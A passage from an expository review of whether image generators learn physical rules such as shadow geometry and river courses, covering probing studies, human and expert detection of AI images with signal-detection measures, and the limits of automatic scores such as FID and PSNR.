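Early in denoising, the window may be wide enough, but noise hides an offset of 40 pixels. By the time the banks are sharp enough to compare, the window has shrunk. Influence can also pass from one step to the next, but a window 5 pixels wide moves it only 2 pixels per step, so twenty late steps would carry it 40 pixels, a third of the way across the trees.

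This applies a theory of tiny pictures to a large one, and self-attention could in principle connect the two stretches of river at any step. But the timing probably matters. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, a theoretical study with experiments on handwritten digits, shows that local denoisers work early and late in the process but must fail during a narrow stage in between. If landscapes behave the same way, a network has to use information from the whole frame during that stage, or the two halves of the river will form independently.

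### The network or the photographs

Researchers disagree about where the locality comes from. Kamb and Ganguli trace it to the convolutional design. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, trace it to the training pictures. They showed that the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutional filters, is local in much the same way, because nearby pixels in their image collections vary together. On specialised collections, the pattern of influence between pixels was very different. If they are right, replacing convolutions with attention won't by itself make a network relate distant parts of a landscape. Distant parts of the training pictures must also carry information about each other.

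Levine and Weiss (2026) argue in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that neither explanation is enough. They trained several versions of one network on the same 1,000 pictures of faces. The standard version, which has three stages that shrink the picture and so widen the window, drew fairly realistic new faces. A version with four stages mostly copied its training pictures, and one with two drew badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels, which limits how much information the network can carry at each position, made the faces blurry.

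The photographs can't explain those differences, because they were the same each time. But the experiment doesn't refute Lukoianov and colleagues, who accept that a network's design affects the quality of its pictures. In a landscape test, two generators trained on the same photographs may therefore break different rules.

Levine and Weiss also show mathematically how a network can learn a great deal about pictures and still miss a rule entirely. A linear denoiser learns only the average picture and how pairs of pixels vary together. If two collections match in both respects, a linear denoiser trained on either will generate the same pictures, even if every picture in one collection obeys a rule that the other breaks. Real generators are not linear and can learn more than this, but experiments are needed to find out how much more.

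### Coarse rules and precise rules

*Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment. The researchers had noticed that popular generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux.1 Dev, drew shadows that did not match the sun's position and reflections that did not match the object in front of the mirror. They picked out the faulty pictures by hand, so the examples show that such errors occur but not how often. Newer models have since replaced most of these generators.

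To measure the problem properly, Han and colleagues trained small diffusion models on simple drawings, 32 pixels wide, that always obeyed a known rule. Each rule had a coarse part and a precise part. In one set of drawings, a sun, a vertical pole and the pole's shadow had to satisfy

l_1 · h_2 = l_2 · h_1

where l_1 is the horizontal distance from the sun to the pole, h_1 is the sun's height above the top of the pole, h_2 is the height of the pole, and l_2 is the length of the shadow. This puts the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow on one straight line. The coarse part of the rule is only that the sun and the shadow lie on opposite sides of the pole.

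A program measured the shapes in 2,000 generated drawings of each kind, after setting aside the 25 to 42 percent of them that had a missing part. The last column below shows how closely the rest followed a straight-line relation between the measured quantities, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Drawing | Coarse rule | Violations | Precise rule | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | Sun and shadow on opposite sides | 1 | Sun, pole top and shadow tip in line | 0.85 |
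| Two rectangles in perspective | Nearer one taller | 0 | Heights in a fixed relation to distance | 0.83 |
| Two touching circles | Different sizes | 0 | One radius √2 times the other | 0.57 |
| Two squares | Upper one smaller | 0 | Lower side 1.5 times the upper | 0.79 |

The networks almost never broke a coarse rule, such as the rule that the sun and the shadow are on opposite sides, because no training picture broke it. But a shadow 20 percent too long looks much like many shadows in the training pictures, and only a comparison with the sun's position reveals the mistake.

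The shadow task was also easier than it looks from its formula. The recipe for the drawings set the sun at twice the height of the pole, which makes h_1 equal to h_2, so the correct shadow was always as long as the sun's distance from the pole. The network only had to match two lengths, and it did so only roughly.

Low resolution does not seem to explain the result. Although one pixel is a tenth of a ten-pixel shadow, the same program found an almost perfect fit when it measured the training drawings. More training raised R² from 0.19 at 200 passes through the data to 0.85 at 400, but continuing to 4,000 passes brought no clear gain, and neither did ten times as many drawings, pictures twice as wide, or networks with up to about nine times as many adjustable weights.

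Han and colleagues also offer a proof that training on the denoising error leaves a constant error in the rule. The proof is weaker support than it looks, because its network handles each patch of the picture with separate neurons and passes no information between patches, so it could hardly enforce a relation between two of them. The experiments are better evidence because they used networks without that limitation.

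Guiding the denoising with a second network, trained to tell precise drawings from coarse ones, raised R² for the shadow task from 0.85 to 0.90. The gain was limited because the second network was right only 60 to 80 percent of the time. This kind of guidance also requires someone to know the rule in advance and produce examples that break it.

Geology has both kinds of rule. The rule that rubble lies below its cliff is coarse, and a generator trained on photographs should rarely break it. The formula for the apparent slope of tilted layers is precise, and a generator that drew layers at 25 degrees where the formula gives 16 would still produce a plausible surface. The rule that the river behind the trees must be at the same level on both sides is simple, but it links distant parts of the picture, whereas everything in the small drawings lay within 32 pixels. A generator could therefore learn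 every coarse rule in those drawings and still get the river wrong.

### Words missing from the captions

Captions impose another limit, because a user can ask only for what the model has learned to connect with words. *Stable Rivers* (Kupferschmidt, Binns and colleagues, 2023) examined this limit in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is now outdated. The study is mainly of historical interest, but few others have compared a generator's training data with the vocabulary of one science.

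In a sample of 12 million pictures from the training data, 54,258 captions contained "waterfall" and 44 contained "riffle", a shallow stretch where water ripples over a coarse bed. Famous places dominated, with "Colorado River" appearing 3,892 times and "Niger River" 40 times. The sample included only pictures that a scoring program had rated as attractive, which probably made the imbalance worse.

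The researchers then generated 30 pictures for each term. "Ditch" tended to produce footpaths. "Pool", which to a river scientist means a deep, slow stretch of a river, produced only swimming pools, even with the word "river" in the prompt. "Pool" appeared in 29,516 captions, too many for rarity to explain the failure. But only 354 of those captions also contained "river", so the model had learned the everyday meaning.

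The caption count of 44 helps explain why the word "riffle" worked unreliably in prompts, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't draw one. A photograph labelled "autumn on the Colorado River" may well show a riffle, and a network can learn what riffles look like without learning their name.

The model also did several things well. Prompts that named coarser material gave coarser beds, although "sand" often gave no river at all. Words from "calm" through "rapids" to "waterfall" gave steadily steeper channels. Water colour generally followed the prompt. Clearer water also tended to appear with steeper channels, beds of cobbles or boulders, and mountains, though no prompt specified those combinations. Steep rivers do tend to have coarse beds, so the model had learned a real pattern from its photographs. Kupferschmidt and colleagues judged most of this by eye and did not check whether each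 river could exist.

### Reading depth inside the network

There is good evidence that image generators represent the distance between the camera and a hill. A network that had learned only patches and captions would have no use for this information. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) found a representation of depth inside an early version of Stable Diffusion, from the same family as the model that confused river pools with swimming pools.

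They used a linear probe. As the network runs, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each position in the picture. The probe estimates depth from them with a weighted sum:

d̂ = w · h + k

where h is the list of activations at one position, d̂ is the estimated depth there, and w and k are values that the researchers fit on one set of pictures and test on another. The generator itself stays unchanged. A weighted sum can do very little computing of its own, so if it works, the activations must already hold depth in a simple form.

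Chen and colleagues fitted their probes on 246 generated pictures and tested them on 371 others. The typical error in relative depth was 0.47, compared with 0.95 for the best result from a network with random weights. A similar probe separated the main object from its background. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe's outline overlapped with the correct one by 0.85, compared with 0.30 for the random network. The probe could outline the object by the second of 15 denoising steps, when a person would see almost nothing but noise in the picture.

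The signal was stronger in the attention layers than in the convolutional ones. That fits the patch theory, because judging depth usually requires information from a large part of the picture. It also suggests where that theory stops applying to large generators.

A probe can show that information is present, but the network may never use it. Researchers can test this by changing the activations during a run and checking whether the picture changes to match. Chen and colleagues altered the activations in the first few steps until the probe's output showed the object shifted by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, then let the network finish. The object's median overlap with its intended position was 0.69 in the new pictures, compared with 0.46 in the originals. Shifting the depth map in the same way also worked, reducing the error from 1.02 to 0.63.

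This is strong evidence that the network uses what the probe reads. But both tests moved an existing map around the frame, so they show control over layout more clearly than over distance. In a smaller set of examples, the researchers added an object to the depth map and then increased its depth. The object appeared farther away, and in one case it also appeared smaller. Because generated scenes have no true distances, the depth labels were also estimates, made by a program that analysed the finished pictures.

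### How far the probes can be trusted

A probe with many adjustable weights might compute depth itself instead of reading it from the model's internal representations. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) checked for this by repeating its tests with a smaller probe. The depth error rose from 0.32 to 0.37 for Wan2.1-14B, a video generator, and from 0.53 to 0.62 for DINOv2, an image model that does not generate pictures. The generator still had the lower error.

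An intervention needs a control too, because any large change to the activations may damage the picture. *From Edges to Depth* (2026), a study of models that analyse pictures, describes a neat one. It removes from the activations only the part that the depth probe reads:

h' = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. It then removes ten random directions in the same way. If removing the probe's direction does far more harm than removing a random one, the depth information is concentrated in that direction.

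Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, tested whether probes detect the scene itself or only something in the picture that correlates with it. He rendered pairs of coloured spheres from many directions, keeping the centre of each sphere at the same pixel, and fitted probes on eight models' activations to recover the viewing direction. At camera positions like those used for fitting, the probes were accurate to within a few degrees, but so was a small network given only the measured sizes and shadows of the spheres. At positions well outside that range, the small network's average error rose to 63 degrees (guessing would give 90), while probes on seven of the eight models stayed within 6 to 8 degrees. So the models' activations contain more than a few visible measurements.

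However, when Ding edited this information in PixArt-α, a text-to-image generator, the objects changed but the viewpoint did not. The information did not control the camera, even though a probe could read it in later layers. A generator may therefore contain a correct description of part of a scene and still draw something that disagrees with it. Generated pictures do contain errors in shadows and perspective that trained classifiers can detect, as a later section explains.

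Current commercial generators also seem to represent a good deal of a scene's structure. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Nano Banana Pro a little extra training to answer questions about a photograph by drawing the answer, for example as a coloured map of depth. On four sets of test pictures, it scored 0.929 for depth, slightly better than the 0.918 scored by Depth Anything 3, a model built to estimate depth. It also beat the best specialist model at estimating which way surfaces face, with an average error of 18.9 degrees against 19.6.

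Gabeur and colleagues conclude that the generator had already learned this and that the extra training mainly taught it how to format its answers. That is plausible, since the training was light and the model drew about as well afterwards. But reading depth from a finished photograph differs from keeping depth consistent while drawing a new picture. The 19-degree error, though the best result available, is also about half the steepness of a scree slope.

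Checking which way a river flows requires even more accurate depth. Suppose a camera is 50 metres above a plain and the network represents a point on the ground 1 kilometre away as 1.1 kilometres away. Along the same line of sight, that puts the point 55 metres below the camera instead of 50. The 5-metre error is larger than the fall of a lowland river, which may be only 1 metre in a kilometre. A network's representation of depth could therefore be good enough to show that a river climbs a ridge, but not which way a gentle river flows.

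### Planning before drawing

Some newer systems plan an image before drawing it, and this step might supply physical knowledge that the pictures did not, because language models are trained on text describing how water flows downhill. How much planning improves the physical consistency of landscapes is still unknown. Nano Banana Pro's good depth estimates don't settle this, because they could reflect the plan, the drawing network or both. The cleanest test would run the same drawing network with and without plans, from the same starting noise, and count the physically impossible rivers in each set. Experiments that state the rule in the prompt, covered in a later section, come close to this test.

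The evidence on patches and rules suggests that a plan should help most with the layout, which the drawing network settles in its first few steps. A network can usually follow a coarse instruction such as "The river passes through a gap in the ridge." A plan could also give the height of the water at every bend, but the drawing network would then have to follow a precise rule to turn those heights into positions in the frame. The networks of Han and colleagues could not reliably match the lengths of two lines.

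## How lay viewers and experts detect implausible images

An image generator that learns coarse rules but misses precise ones will make errors that many people never think to check for. Whether viewers find them depends partly on what they are trying to judge. In most experiments, viewers in effect judge whether an AI made the image, while in the landscape test they judge whether the scene could exist.

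An unedited photograph always shows something that could exist, so a geologist who correctly finds an impossible river in a supposed photograph has also shown that the photograph isn't genuine. But recognising an image as AI-made doesn't show that its geology is impossible. A viewer may identify a generated valley by its waxy grass without knowing whether its rivers are plausible, and they may well be. In paintings and drawings, an impossible detail doesn't indicate AI, because people sometimes draw impossible things.

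*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) separates stylistic artifacts in generated photographs, such as an unnaturally glossy finish, from anatomy, objects or physics that could not work. A glossy finish suggests that an AI made the picture, but it isn't evidence that the scene is impossible.

### Hits and false alarms

Researchers can score either question as a detection task. If the targets are AI-made pictures, a hit means calling one fake, and a false alarm means calling a real picture fake. A viewer can get more hits just by saying "fake" more often, but the false alarms will rise too.

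Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two kinds of picture apart from the readiness to say "fake". As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, the simplest version treats the evidence that a viewer receives as varying along a bell curve. Real pictures produce one curve, and fakes produce another of the same width but higher up the scale. The viewer sets a threshold and says "fake" to everything above it. The sensitivity index d′ is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations:

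d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A viewer with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16% therefore has a d′ of about 1 − (−1), or 2.

A d′ of 0 means the viewer cannot tell real images from generated ones, and *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* treats 3 as close to perfect. The score can also be negative. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, ordinary viewers without training averaged about −0.5, because they called real faces fake more often than they called generated faces fake. Super-recognizers, people who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, averaged about 0.

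A companion measure describes the viewer's threshold:

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

When fakes are the targets, a negative c means viewers lean towards answering "fake", and a positive c means they lean towards "real". Some studies treat real pictures as the targets, which reverses the signs.

Suppose two geologists each look at 50 generated landscapes and 50 photographs of real ones. One calls every odd scene fake. She catches 46 of the generated pictures (92 percent) but also rejects 30 of the photographs (60 percent), so her d′ is 1.41 − 0.25, or about 1.2. Her colleague catches 42 of the generated pictures (84 percent) and rejects 8 photographs (16 percent), which gives him a d′ of about 2.0. He is the better detector, but on a test with only generated pictures she would have scored higher, 92 percent to 84. Many of her false alarms would probably be rare but real scenes, such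 as a river that splits between two basins.

Someone who called all 100 pictures fake would have a 100% hit rate without showing any ability to tell fake pictures from real ones. The formula can't produce a d′ for these answers because z(100%) is infinite. A standard correction adds 0.5 to each count of "fake" answers and 1 to each total, which gives a d′ of 0.

### What lay viewers notice

Published detection rates for lay viewers range from near chance to almost 90 percent. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people in their twenties sorted portraits correctly 88.5 percent of the time, and people in their fifties 71.8 percent. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 users of a website averaged 54 percent.

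The choice of pictures probably explains much of the gap. Pavão used 120 images selected for their difficulty, and his users spent about seven seconds on each. Accuracy also varies widely between pictures within a single experiment. Viewers in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts* correctly identified 76 percent of the generated images and 74 percent of the real photographs, but accuracy on individual real photographs ranged from 28 to 92 percent.

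Viewers may find it harder to tell whether a human or an AI made a landscape than a portrait. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) cites an older experiment with paintings in which viewers judged this correctly 69 percent of the time for portraits, but only 53 percent for landscapes. One plausible reason is that people have studied faces since infancy, while few have thought about how valleys form. That is still true, although generators have changed a great deal since the experiment.

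### Terrain that looks real

Rajasekaran, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *PTRM*, came closer to the landscape test by isolating the shape of the ground. They took 150 elevation models of real terrain from a Space Shuttle radar survey and made 150 synthetic ones with six standard computer-graphics methods, none of them an AI image generator. Each model covered an area roughly 100 kilometres wide. A program drew all 300 from the same angle, with the same lighting and surface, and without water, snow or plants.

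Online workers then saw one real and one synthetic terrain side by side and chose the one that looked more realistic. Each choice gave that terrain one point. The first experiment collected 3,750 choices from 70 people, and every type of real terrain scored higher than every type of synthetic terrain.

For the second experiment, the researchers trained a neural network to carry features from one collection to the other. It could redraw a real terrain with the landforms typical of synthetic ones, or the reverse. This time 128 people made 22,500 choices, with these average scores:

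| Terrain | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Real, by type | 67 to 80 |
| Synthetic, with features of real terrain | 71 |
| Synthetic, with simulated crumbling of steep slopes | 41 |
| Real, with features of synthetic terrain | 40 |
| Synthetic, plain random noise | 34 |
| Synthetic, with simulated river erosion | 33 |
| Synthetic, three other methods | 8 to 28 |

Adding synthetic features to real terrain lowered its score to the level of the best synthetic terrain. Adding real features to synthetic terrain raised its score enough that Rajasekaran and colleagues found no significant difference from real terrain. However, they used a strict threshold of p < 0.01, and one of their two tests gave p = 0.02, which many researchers would count as significant.

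They then tried to predict the scores from the ground itself. A program compared each point of an elevation model with the ground in eight directions around it and assigned it to one of ten landform types, such as valley, ridge, spur or slope. Their Perceived Terrain Realism Metric (PTRM) is a weighted sum:

PTRM = (k + w_1 · G_1 + … + w_10 · G_10) / 69.96

Here G_i is the normalised frequency of landform type i, and the constant k and weights w_i come from fitting the formula to the viewers' scores. The metric accounted for 72 percent of the variation in scores. Terrain with many valleys and ridges tended to score high, and terrain with a lot of plain slope tended to score low. The individual weights are hard to interpret because the frequencies of some landform types rise and fall almost together. For example, plain slope has the largest positive weight, even though terrain with a lot of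 it tended to score low.

A high score does not mean that a terrain could exist. Scores for real terrains carved by rivers differed by as much as 58 points, though all of them exist. Simulated river erosion also scored low. Viewers found it about as realistic as plain noise, even though the simulation had water run downhill and wear away the ground, while no physical process shaped the noise.

Another weakness of the metric is that it counts landforms without regard to where they are. If someone cut the elevation model of a real mountain range into squares 10 kilometres wide and shuffled them, almost every large river would run into a cliff. The metric would hardly change, because the landform frequencies would change only near the seams. Rajasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that their landform types do not capture rivers and large valleys. They also deliberately recruited non-experts,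 and suggest repeating the study with professional geologists.

### Artists

In the largest comparison of lay viewers and experts, *Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024), participants saw human artworks mixed with pictures from five generators that newer models have since replaced. The participants were 177 online workers, 3,803 professional artists, and 13 artists the research team knew were experienced at spotting AI images. The last column below gives d′, calculated here from the published rates.

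| Group | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 59% | 41% | 0.5 |
| Professional artists | 75% | 24% | 1.4 |
| Experienced detectors | 85% | 21% | 1.9 |

Artistic training evidently helps, but the professionals were volunteers from social media and the 13 experts had practised this exact task. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of their advantage came from knowledge of art and how much from familiarity with generators. Ha and colleagues also discarded "not sure" answers, which probably raised every group's score.

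The experts' reasons are more useful than their scores. Some reasons were based on rules from their field. For example, the experts considered one generated watercolour physically impossible because it showed white quills painted over a dark background, and watercolour is transparent. Some painters do add opaque white, so this rule has exceptions. Other reasons concerned style, such as AI pictures looking too clean.

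Sometimes an expert found a real error but wrongly concluded that an AI had made the image. In one painting of a moonlit bedroom, the shadow of a window latch did not line up with the latch. Experts took this as a sign of AI, but a human artist had been careless. Their judgment was a false alarm about AI, though they would have been right if asked whether light could fall that way.

Hive, a commercial program trained on labelled examples rather than rules of art, was the best detector in the study. It classified 98 percent of the pictures correctly and never labelled a human work as AI-generated. Near-perfect detection of AI images is therefore not evidence that a detector can judge what the images depict.

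### Radiologists

*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test of 17 radiologists from six countries. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of X-rays without knowing that ChatGPT had made some of them. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41 percent of the radiologists identified AI-generated images. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) gives this figure as seven of the 17 radiologists.

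Once they knew that the set contained fakes, the radiologists were right 75 percent of the time on average, with individual scores from 58 to 92 percent. Years of experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better than the others. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes another study in which experience had no effect. The relevant speciality may matter more than experience, so river specialists should probably judge the rivers in a landscape test.

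Mickael Tordjman, who led the RSNA study, said that fake X-rays "often look too perfect". Their bones are too smooth, their lungs too symmetrical and their fractures too clean. Few of these signs are impossible in a real patient, so they are more like the glossy finish of a generated photograph than a physical error such as a river running along a ridge.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested two newer generators, GPT Image 2 and a preview version of Google's Nano Banana Pro. Four radiologists looked at 1,280 generated chest X-rays and 320 real ones, one at a time. They caught 45.0 percent of the fakes and mistook 7.6 percent of the real X-rays for fakes. They could therefore tell the two kinds apart to some extent (d′ of about 1.3) but strongly favored answering "real" (c of about 0.8). They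 caught 56 percent of the fakes when the generator had worked from text alone, but 34 percent when it had worked from a healthy person's X-ray.

Fake X-rays made up 80 percent of the set, a far higher share than in any hospital. If only one X-ray in 100 were fake and the radiologists had the same hit and false-alarm rates, about 94 percent of the images they called fake would be real.

The radiologists also disagreed with each other. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.31 for X-rays generated from text and 0.13 for those based on a real X-ray.

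In a follow-up, each radiologist saw the fakes based on real X-rays that he or she had missed, this time beside a real X-ray of the same disease, and had to pick the fake. They succeeded in 82 percent of these trials, where guessing would give 50. A forced choice removes any general lean towards "real", but that probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. On the bell-curve model, the share of correct choices should be

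Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ reverses z and turns a position on the curve back into a proportion. The d′ for this kind of fake was about 1.0, which predicts 76 percent for an ordinary selection, and these were the ones that had already fooled the reader. The calculation is rough because it pools four very different readers, but a real example alongside seems to have shown them what to look for.

Wang and colleagues say that they did not test whether the anatomy or the disease was correct. A radiologist might notice that the heart in a generated X-ray is in an implausible position but still accept the image as real, assuming that the patient has a rare condition.

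### Roots in a line-up

In *Synthetic Scientific Image Generation with VAE, GAN, and Diffusion Model Architectures* (2025), Sordo, Chagnon and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory examined whether generated images were scientifically correct. They generated X-ray scans of sediment and composite fibres, and pictures of plant roots. They scored the images with standard automatic metrics, which the next section explains, and also had specialists examine them. All the generators they used were already old in 2025.

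The scores differed most clearly from the specialists' judgments for the roots. An editing method called DiffEdit came first on three of the four scores, two of which compare each output with the original picture, but it left unnatural black or coloured marks on the roots. It scored well largely because its outputs stayed close to the originals. Pictures edited with DALL-E 2 looked convincing, but some of the roots branched more than real roots plausibly could.

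Specialists didn't always do well either. Berkeley Lab quotes Peter Andeer, a research scientist and co-author of the paper, as saying that he and several colleagues had failed to pick the real root images out of line-ups. The anecdote includes no figures, so how often they failed is unknown. It doesn't contradict the finding about branching, because picking out the real image is a different task from counting a root's branches and comparing them with what the species can produce. A generated root that branches slightly too much may not stand out in a line-up, especially if real roots vary widely.

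### One image, 412 interpretations

A landscape test marked by experts depends on their reliability, and the best evidence on geologists is discouraging. Bond, Gibbs and colleagues (2007), in *What do you think this is?*, gave 412 geoscientists the same seismic section and asked each for one interpretation. The researchers had created the section by building a geological model and calculating the echoes it would produce, so they knew the answer. In the model, stretching first made a fault, and squeezing later pushed the rock back along it, a history that geologists call inversion.

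Only 21 percent of the participants showed both stretching and squeezing anywhere in the section, and 10 percent showed both on a single fault, as in the model. The most common answer was squeezing alone, at 26 percent. Only 23 percent marked all three main strands of the fault.

These figures somewhat understate geologists' skill. Bond and colleagues could not classify 32 percent of the answers, and about 31 percent of the rest included inversion. They also designed the section to allow several geologically sound interpretations, so an answer that missed the intended history was not necessarily a bad one. Participants could not test their interpretations by restoring the section or collecting more data, as geologists normally would.

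Experience again made no difference. Among both students and people with more than 15 years of experience, 76 percent gave an answer that did not match the model. Two people in the experienced group marked the same features near the top of the section as faults, although the model had no fault there. The specialist in squeezed rock drew faults caused by squeezing, and the specialist in stretched rock drew faults caused by stretching.

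Bond and colleagues link such cases to known biases. People tend to favor the idea they used most recently, stick to their first impression, and look for evidence that supports it. But expertise did not determine the answers across the whole group. Specialists in inversion identified it 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for everyone else.

How people worked was a better guide. Bond and colleagues counted how many of five techniques each participant used, such as tracing layers, writing notes or sketching how the structure had developed.

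| Techniques used | Participants | Answers that included inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 13% |
| 2 | 202 | 25% |
| 3 | 31 | 52% |
| 4 | 2 | 100% |

More careful people may use more techniques, so the table does not prove that sketching would have helped the others. But it is consistent with later advice in *Increasing the quality of seismic interpretation* (Macrae et al., 2016), which cites a proposal to draw several interpretations and check each against accepted geological rules.

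That advice also applies to landscape tests. A grader who considers only one geological history, and finds that it doesn't fit, may call a possible landscape impossible. Tectonic inversion, for example, leaves signs of both stretching and squeezing in the same rock.

### Checking the markers

A tester can guard against one geologist's habits by using several who work independently. If each of three wrongly rejects 20 percent of possible landscapes, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote wrongly rejects only about 10 percent:

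3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Real markers share training and textbooks, so the benefit of voting will usually be smaller. If none of the three has heard of rivers that split between basins, they will wrongly reject a picture of one even when they vote.

Percentage agreement can hide this problem as well as the opposite one. Suppose two geologists each pass 90 percent of the pictures. They would agree on 82 percent of them by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²), so agreeing on 85 percent is barely an achievement. Kappa corrects for this:

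κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.17.

High agreement between experts does not guarantee accuracy. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two experienced neuroradiologists tried to tell real brain scans from synthetic ones. Both called nearly every scan real. Their agreement was strong, at 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they were right only 49 and 52 percent of the time.

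Disagreements are easier to settle when markers write down their reasons. A second geologist can check a claim such as "the river crosses the ridge left of centre, and there is no gap", while "the valley looks wrong" may be a reaction to the glossy finish. Reasons also show whether a marker was judging the geology. If a reason mentions only smooth textures or strange grass, the tester should not count it as a geological error.

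The set also needs photographs of real landscapes, including some rare ones, so that the tester can measure how often viewers wrongly reject a real scene. Viewers should not be able to identify the photographs by anything except the landscape. Ha and colleagues cropped signatures out of the human artworks and made every picture square, because the generated ones were square and often unsigned. The tester also needs enough photographs to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. If a geologist rejects 4 of 50 photographs, the measured rate is 8 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 19 percent.

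False alarms can distort a generator's result badly. If v is the true share of impossible pictures, h the markers' hit rate and f their false-alarm rate, the share of pictures they reject is

q = h · v + f · (1 − v), so v = (q − f) / (h − f)

Suppose markers reject 84 percent of impossible landscapes and 16 percent of possible ones. If they reject 25 of 100 generated landscapes, the best estimate of the share that is impossible is (0.25 − 0.16) / (0.84 − 0.16), or about 13 percent. Reporting 25 percent would overstate the generator's failure rate by nearly a factor of two.

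Real photographs can be used to measure f but not h. The tester knows which pictures an AI made but not which generated landscapes could exist, and so has to make some impossible landscapes on purpose, much as Bond and colleagues built a seismic section from a known model. One way is to draw a real valley from its elevation model, then raise a ridge across the river and leave the water on its old course. These planted errors may be more obvious than a generator's own, which would make h too high and the corrected failure rate too low.

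## Automatic scores: resemblance to real images and measured rules

Expert marking is slow and geologists often disagree, so developers mostly use programs to score image generators. A program can mark 10,000 landscapes overnight and would give them the same marks the next day. But most of these scores measure how closely pictures resemble real ones or match their captions, and drawing a river across a ridge can leave both scores almost unchanged. A few programs measure a rule directly, such as the direction of a shadow or the course of water over a grid of heights, which is closer to the landscape test.

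### Resemblance to real pictures and captions

The most common score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. It compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A program passes each picture through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and keeps 2,048 numbers that the network produces along the way. For each set it then calculates the average of those numbers, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which records how pairs of them vary together:

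FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The subscript r stands for real, g stands for generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. With only one number per picture, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the real pictures average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the FID is 1.25.

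FID scores a whole set of images, so it can't identify a faulty one. A generator that produced the right mix of snow, forest and water could have a low FID even if a third of its rivers crossed ridges, unless that error happened to change the numbers Inception computes from the images. Harmless differences, such as warmer colours, can also raise FID.

CLIPScore, from 2021, measures how well a picture matches its caption. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. The score depends on the angle between the two lists:

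CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(picture, caption), 0)

The caption "A river winding through mountains in autumn" fits the river on the ridge about as well as it fits a correct river. Adding "the river flows downhill" would probably not help much, because people rarely write that in photo captions.

Other scores compare a picture with one correct version of it. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the average squared error between pixels. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and averages the results:

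SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + C_1)(2σ_xy + C_2) / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C_1)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C_2)]

In each window, μ is the average brightness of picture x or y, σ² is its variance, σ_xy is the covariance between the two pictures, and the constants C_1 and C_2 prevent division by zero.

PSNR, on which higher is better, can rank an unchanged picture above a correct edit. Suppose a user gives an editing model the picture of the river on the ridge and asks it to cut a proper gap, which would cover 0.2 percent of the frame. If the model returns the picture unchanged, and the pixels in that area are wrong by 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the average squared error is 0.00018 and the PSNR is 37 decibels. If the model cuts the gap perfectly but makes the whole picture brighter by 0.05, the error is 0.0025 and the PSNR is 26 decibels. Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image Editing Models Understand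 Lighting?*, report the same problem. When they asked models to switch a lamp on or off, leaving the picture unchanged sometimes got the best score.

A low score can also be deserved. *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?* (2025) compared Google's model with specialist programs on 40 sets of test pictures. The model's results looked better but scored lower against the reference pictures, and it often invented plausible fine detail. That hardly matters in a holiday photograph, but it would in a picture of a rock face that a geologist wanted to measure. In the Berkeley Lab study of plant roots, by contrast, the method with the best scores left unnatural marks.

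### Rankings by preference

Rankings by human vote avoid the need for a reference picture, but their results depend on what the voters notice. Suppose generator A draws a valid river in 95 percent of its landscapes and generator B in 60 percent. The voters don't check rivers, and they slightly prefer B's lighting, so they choose B 55 percent of the time. B's lead on the Elo scale is

400 × log₁₀(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 35 points

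That is more than the 24 points between first and third place on Artificial Analysis' text-to-image leaderboard. An Elo rating also only compares generators with each other, so one would still come first even if they all drew impossible rivers.

### SciGenBench

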